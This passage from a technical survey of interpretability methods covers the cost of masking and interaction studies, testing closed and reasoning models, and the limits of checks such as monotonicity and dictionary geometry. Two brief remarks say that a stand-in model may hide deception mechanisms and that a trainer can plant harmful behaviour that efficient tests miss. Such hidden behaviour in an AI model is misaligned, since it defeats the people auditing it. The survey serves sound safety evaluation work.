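| Additive fit to masked text | Log-probabilities | 32 or more per text | Estimate | Llama-3-8B, Cohen-Wang and colleagues |
| Interactions in masked text | Log-probabilities | 2n log₂ n to 8n log₂ n for n inputs | Estimate | Llama-3.1-8B, Butler and colleagues; GPT-4o mini, Kang and colleagues |
| Share of active units | Activations | 1 per sample text | Estimate | Nemotron-H 8B, Zhu and colleagues |
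| Adding a vector to an activation | Activations | 2 per prompt | Estimate | Gemma-3-12B, Tripathy and Buckmann |
| Cosines between feature directions | Weights and a dictionary | None | Exact for that dictionary | Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues |
| Lipschitz bound | Weights | None | Certificate, usually too loose to use | 145 million parameters, Newhouse and colleagues |
| Stability of one attention head | Weights | None, but a long calculation | Certificate | GPT-2 small, Zhang and colleagues |
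| Proof about a whole network | Weights | None, but a long calculation | Certificate or counterexample | VGG16; for transformer classifiers, 76,000 parameters, Ladner and colleagues |

### What the runs cost

For an interaction study, Butler and colleagues use up to 8n log₂ n maskings of a text with n inputs. This rule of thumb assumes that the number of large coefficients grows in proportion to n, and that finding each one takes a number of runs proportional to log n. It gives 8 × 128 × 7 = 7,168 runs for 128 passages and 8 × 512 × 9 = 36,864 runs for 512 words. Butler and colleagues used another 1,000 runs per text to measure R² on new maskings. A monotonicity test with 3,000 pairs and five repeats takes 3,000 × 2 × 5 = 30,000 runs.

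Providers usually charge by the token, and prices differ widely between models. The costs below assume $1 per million input tokens, so an analyst can multiply them by the actual price in dollars per million. They also assume that each passage has 100 tokens and that the analyst deletes half of those tokens in each run.

| Study | Runs | Tokens per prompt | Cost at $1 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
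| Interactions among 128 passages | 7,168 | 6,400 | $46 |
| Interactions among 512 words | 36,864 | 700 | $26 |
| Monotonicity, 3,000 pairs | 30,000 | 500 | $15 |

The study with the fewest runs costs the most because its prompts are long. Repeating the 512-word study on 100 film reviews would take 3.7 million runs and cost about $2,600.

The output costs little if the model answers with one word. If it writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning first, the monotonicity test produces 150 million output tokens. At an assumed $10 per million, that adds $1,500 to the $15 for the prompts.

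Experiments inside a model can take many runs. Butler and colleagues used 600,000 when they switched off attention heads, one for each combination of 5,000 subsets of heads and 120 questions. But an analyst can calculate all the cosines between 65,536 directions with one matrix product and no model runs. The result has 4.3 billion entries and fills 17 GB, so it's easier to calculate it in blocks and keep only the largest cosines. Most of the computation goes into training the dictionary that provides the directions.

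### Closed models

Customers of a closed model don't get its weights or activations, so they can't compute certificates, Lipschitz bounds or cosines, count active units, or change activations. Many closed models also return text without log-probabilities, so customers have to estimate a probability by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers.

Detecting small effects then takes many more runs. The 0.1 drop in the margin from the mortgage claim corresponds to at most 2.5 percentage points, and the analyst needs about 3,200 answers to each prompt for a drop of that size to equal two standard errors. Testing the 299 pairs therefore takes 1.9 million runs instead of 598. A drop of 20 points needs only about 50 answers per prompt, so a claim about large drops is still practical to test.

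Noise affects interaction studies less, because each coefficient averages over all the maskings. With 7,168 yes-or-no answers, one for each masking, a coefficient has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points. But 128 passages form 8,128 pairs, and the largest of that many coefficients could reach about 2.4 points by chance, so only larger interactions would be distinguishable from noise.

Some interfaces return log-probabilities only for text the model has just written. That is enough for a one-word answer, but not for computing the perplexity of the model's original answer after part of the prompt is masked, because the model may then write something different.

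A provider may update the model during a study, and the effect of the update could be mistaken for the effect of the edit that distinguishes the two prompts in a pair. The analyst should request a fixed version of the model if there is one, and run the two prompts of each pair close together and in random order.

### Reasoning and tools

A reasoning model writes a long text before it answers, and the network runs again for every token. A proof about a single run of the network therefore guarantees little about the answer. Suppose someone proved that an edit to the prompt changes the next token in at most 0.1% of cases, whatever the model has written so far. Over 5,000 tokens, this guarantees only a 0.7% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰) that the reasoning stays the same.

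Log-probabilities can also mislead when a model reasons before it answers. By the time the model writes "approve", its reasoning has often settled the decision, so the probability of that word may be close to 100% even if half of all attempts end in "deny". The analyst should instead measure the share of attempts that end in each answer. In a masking study, the model must also write new reasoning for each masking, because the old reasoning may repeat information from the masked passages.

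If the model searches the web or runs code, its answer also depends on what these tools return, which can differ between the two prompts of a pair. Replaying recorded results removes that difference, but the analyst is then testing a different function from the one users get.

Tests that compare final answers still work, including tests of monotonicity and rewording. The mixed difference also works if the analyst calculates it from the share of each answer. To detect an interaction of 10 percentage points, the analyst needs about 400 answers to each of the four prompts.

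### Where to start

With outputs only, a sensible order is:

1. Ask 50 typical prompts 20 times each without changing them. These 1,000 runs show how much the answers vary, which determines how many repeats the later tests need.
2. Search for counterexamples in the cases that would do the most harm. If runs are expensive, search on an open model first and try whatever turns up on the closed one. A confirmed violation of a claim that allows no exceptions makes a random sample unnecessary.
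3. If the search finds nothing, or if the claim allows exceptions, test random pairs to estimate the violation rate.
4. Paraphrase the same prompts and compare the effects, as a control for the change in wording.
5. Test interactions last, because a full study takes thousands of runs for each text. Start with mixed differences for a few important passages.

An analyst with the weights should start with the same tests, because most claims are about what the model does. The tests also take less compute if the model answers without reasoning first, since one run gives the margin directly. The next step is an additive fit with at least 32 maskings per text. If its R² on new maskings is high, a full interaction study would add little.

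The analyst should check the angles between feature directions later, because the angles depend on the dictionary. The analyst should then change one direction and measure what else changes.

Solvers are worth trying only on a small part, such as a classifier with a few thousand parameters that reads the model's activations. Any proof covers the classifier but not the language model that supplies its input. A Lipschitz bound for the whole model is not worth the effort, since even a transformer that Newhouse and colleagues trained under such a bound needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴ to match the accuracy of ordinary training.

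## What a passed check says about a model's behaviour

A passed check rules out behaviour that the analyst would otherwise have to test for. For example, a masked-input function of four passages that returns "yes" or "no" has 16 possible maskings, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such functions. Only 168 of them are monotone, meaning that restoring a passage never turns a "yes" into a "no". With five passages, monotonicity reduces the possibilities from about 4.3 billion to 7,581. If a monotone function returns "yes" when only the first of the five passages is present, it also returns "yes" for the other 15 maskings that keep that passage, so the analyst doesn't have to run them.

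Sudjianto and Zhang argue that such properties make a model interpretable. They think engineers should constrain a model's design instead of explaining an unconstrained model afterwards. But they acknowledge that interpretability is loosely defined and has no common numerical measure, so no independent score can show whether the constraints achieve it.

### Different mechanisms behind one property

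The 168 monotone functions include "at least one passage is present", "all four are present" and "the third is present". Passing a monotonicity test doesn't show which of these the model computes.

Even knowing a model's output for every input wouldn't reveal its mechanism. The larger of two numbers a and b equals a + ReLU(b − a) and also equals b + ReLU(a − b). Networks built from these two formulas always give the same output, so no test of outputs can distinguish them. If a is 3 and b is 5, both return 5. But if an analyst sets the ReLU's output to zero, the first network returns 3 and the second still returns 5.

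The same problem affects the simpler stand-ins that analysts study in place of a model. Sparse autoencoders with different random starting values can learn very different directions and still pass the same sparsity check, as *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a stand-in may contain mechanisms that the original model lacks. If researchers find no deception mechanism in the stand-in, they have learned little about whether the original model is safe.

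Some decisions don't require knowing how a network does its calculation. If a bank only needs to know that a higher credit score never raises the predicted risk, a proof of monotonicity is enough. An engineer who plans to remove or edit part of the network also needs to know how the calculation works.

### Lipton and Räz on simple models

Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that "interpretable" has several meanings and that anyone who calls a model interpretable must specify which one they mean. The word can mean that a person could work through the whole calculation, that each part has an intuitive meaning, or that the training method is well understood. Linear models do well on the last. But nobody can work through a linear model with thousands of inputs, and its weights can be misleading.

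Lipton's example is a model of flu risk, in which the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on which other inputs the model receives. Suppose vaccination lowers the risk from 20% to 15% for older people and from 10% to 5% for younger people. The two groups are the same size, and 80% of older people and 20% of younger people are vaccinated. The average risk is then 13% for vaccinated people and 12% for unvaccinated people. A linear model that receives age gives vaccination a weight of −5 points, while one that doesn't gives it +1, even though both models are additive, monotone and smooth.

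The checks are still right about both models, since the one without age does predict a higher risk for vaccinated people, but they don't support a conclusion about vaccines. Lipton also points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending the same amount. A credit score would stay monotone in that ratio even if so many people did this that the ratio no longer predicted who would repay.

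Lipton's demand for a specific definition is easier to meet for a property such as monotonicity than for interpretability in general. People can test the claim that a model is monotone in credit score over a given range, whether or not they call the model interpretable.

Räz (2022), in *ML Interpretability*, compares linear models with small decision trees, both of which researchers commonly regard as highly interpretable. A small tree need not be linear, smooth, continuous or monotone, and the only functions that both can compute are constants. Räz concludes that no simple list of mathematical properties defines interpretability.

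Räz finds that people understand linear models and decision trees in different ways. In a linear model, a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so a reader who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them. A reader can't infer a tree's prediction in one region from its prediction in another, but can see from the diagram how the tree divides up the inputs. Sudjianto and Zhang give decision trees four stars for interpretability near one input and only 2.5 for the whole dataset. Räz's argument suggests that the second rating is too low for a small tree, because a reader can take in the whole diagram.

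Räz thinks interpretability is still meaningful despite this variety. He points out that mathematicians use different methods to prove different theorems and can still check each proof. He also lists four things that make a model harder to understand: more inputs, a larger model, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complex interactions. Sparsity and additivity limit most of these, so the properties can help even though they don't define interpretability. A sparse model, such as a small tree, may still be easy to understand even if it fails several of the five checks.

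### Inputs unlike those tested

Analysts usually measure a property on familiar inputs, and the result may not hold for unfamiliar ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to close brackets correctly, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. One attention head finds the matching open bracket by comparing vectors from different positions. The researchers simplified these vectors by keeping only the directions in which they varied most, then counted how often the simplified and original models made the same prediction.

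The simplified model, using four directions, agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still nearly perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. An analyst who relied on the simplified model would have expected the original to do much worse than it did.

A second simplification, which made the head attend only to the position with the highest score, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original well except when brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those inputs, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model slightly more often. More varied data wouldn't have fixed this, because the simplification didn't use any data.

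Friedman and colleagues suggest that some directions vary little on familiar inputs but matter on new ones. A measure such as R² would give these directions little weight.

Dictionaries of feature directions have a similar problem. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, replaced the output of a feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small with a dictionary's reconstruction of it. On prompts that tend to make language models state falsehoods, this changed the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy) by 0.047. After they adjusted the directions using about 2,000 activations from these prompts, the change was 0.0014. On Llama-3.1-8B with a sparse autoencoder, the same method reduced the change only from 0.065 to 0.060, so unfamiliar text may explain little of the error there.

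Some internal measurements can help predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used internal activations to predict whether a model's answers would be correct on tasks that included manipulating symbols, recalling facts and following instructions. On unfamiliar inputs, methods based on activations that help cause the model's behaviour predicted correctness better than methods that ignored causes. An analyst therefore has more reason to rely on an internal property if changing the activations has the expected effect.

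A certificate doesn't have this weakness inside its stated region.

### Failures that an average hides

Friedman and colleagues also trained models on Java code and simplified one attention head at a time. For most heads this made little difference. But when the next character belonged to a name that had appeared earlier, simplifying one particular head reduced agreement with the original model's correct predictions to 75% on Java and as little as 61% on other programming languages. That head appears to copy repeated words. An average over all heads and characters would have hidden most of this drop.

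Lipton observes that trust can depend on which cases a model gets right, as well as how many. Suppose one model makes a $10 mistake in 1% of cases, and another makes a $1 million mistake in one case out of 100,000. The second model is wrong far less often, but its mistakes cost an average of $10 per case, compared with 10 cents for the first. A random sample of 3,000 cases would probably include none of the second model's mistakes. The analyst should therefore report results separately for the groups where mistakes do the most harm. Someone who trains a model can also plant harmful behaviour that efficient tests fail to detect.

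### Testing a property by its predictions

A practical standard is whether the property helps an analyst predict the model's outputs, or the effects of an intervention, on inputs that weren't used to measure it. These predictions should be better than those of a baseline that doesn't use the property but gets the same number of model runs, since extra data could otherwise explain the difference. Some of the test inputs should also be unlike the ones used to measure the property.

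The choice of baseline matters even for the small function f = 2x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂. Suppose an analyst knows that f(0.2, 0.5) = 0.8 and f(0.4, 0.6) = 1.16, and wants to predict f(0.3, 0.55). Because f increases in both inputs over this range, the answer must lie between 0.8 and 1.16, and the midpoint, 0.98, is close to the true value of 0.985. But the analyst could have made the same prediction without knowing that f is monotonic, by averaging the two known values. Monotonicity adds a guarantee that the error is at most 0.18.

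### Choosing which attention heads to keep

Including interactions between attention heads improved predictions in the experiment where Butler and colleagues switched off heads in Llama-3.1-8B. On held-out history questions, the model was more accurate with heads chosen by ProxySPEX, which includes interactions, than with heads chosen by a linear fit.

Including interactions in a fit can help an analyst choose which heads to keep. Suppose accuracy is 60% without heads A, B and C. Having A, B or both adds 20 points, and C always adds 5. Averaged over random subsets, A and B each add 10 points, so a linear fit ranks them above C. An analyst who can keep only two heads would choose A and B and get 80%. With the interaction between A and B included, the analyst can see that B adds nothing when A is present, and keep A and C for 85%.

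ProxySPEX had a consistent advantage across the model's first three layers, three middle layers and last three layers, with three different numbers of heads kept in each group. With only 111 test questions, each accuracy has a standard error of up to 4.7 percentage points, so a small difference in one comparison would be weak evidence. The consistency across nine settings is better evidence, although all nine used the same questions.

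This meets the standard for familiar inputs, since the test questions came from the same history exam. It doesn't fully isolate the value of interactions, because ProxySPEX might also estimate the heads' separate effects better than the linear fit does. An analyst could check this by deleting the interaction terms from the ProxySPEX fit and choosing the heads again. The result also depends on how the researchers removed heads. They scaled up what remained in each layer, doubling it if half of the heads were gone, and other methods might lead to a different choice of heads.

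### A perfect score that predicted little

Lim and colleagues give an example of a property that held exactly but was a poor guide. They measured the gap between the space that a dictionary's main directions span and the space that the model's activations mostly occupy on new text, where a gap of zero means the two spaces are the same. Like near-orthogonality, this gap depends on angles between directions, though it isn't one of the five properties.

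They then removed the 32 most important feature directions for each prediction and measured how far the model's logit fell. A higher score means that the dictionary had identified directions with a larger effect on the output. These are the results for four versions of a dictionary for GPT-2 small:

| Dictionary | Gap | Effect of removing directions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Refitted to the new text | 5.88 | 0.85 |
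| Rotated to close the gap, then refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |

In the first three rows, a smaller gap goes with a larger effect, but the dictionary with the smallest gap is the worst of the four.

An analyst can't tell from the gap whether each direction is paired with the right reading. Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), with readings of 3 and 1 for the activation (3, 1, 0). If the analyst swaps the directions but keeps the readings in place, the dictionary still spans the same plane, so the gap is still zero, but the reconstruction becomes (1, 3, 0). Refitting corrects errors of this kind but brings back a small gap.

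The orthogonality penalty in Gemma 2 2B had a similar problem, since two of the dictionaries with less overlap had larger side effects than the one trained without a penalty. Angles are quick to compute and can suggest which dictionaries to try, but the analyst should choose between them by changing directions on held-out text and measuring the effect on the output.
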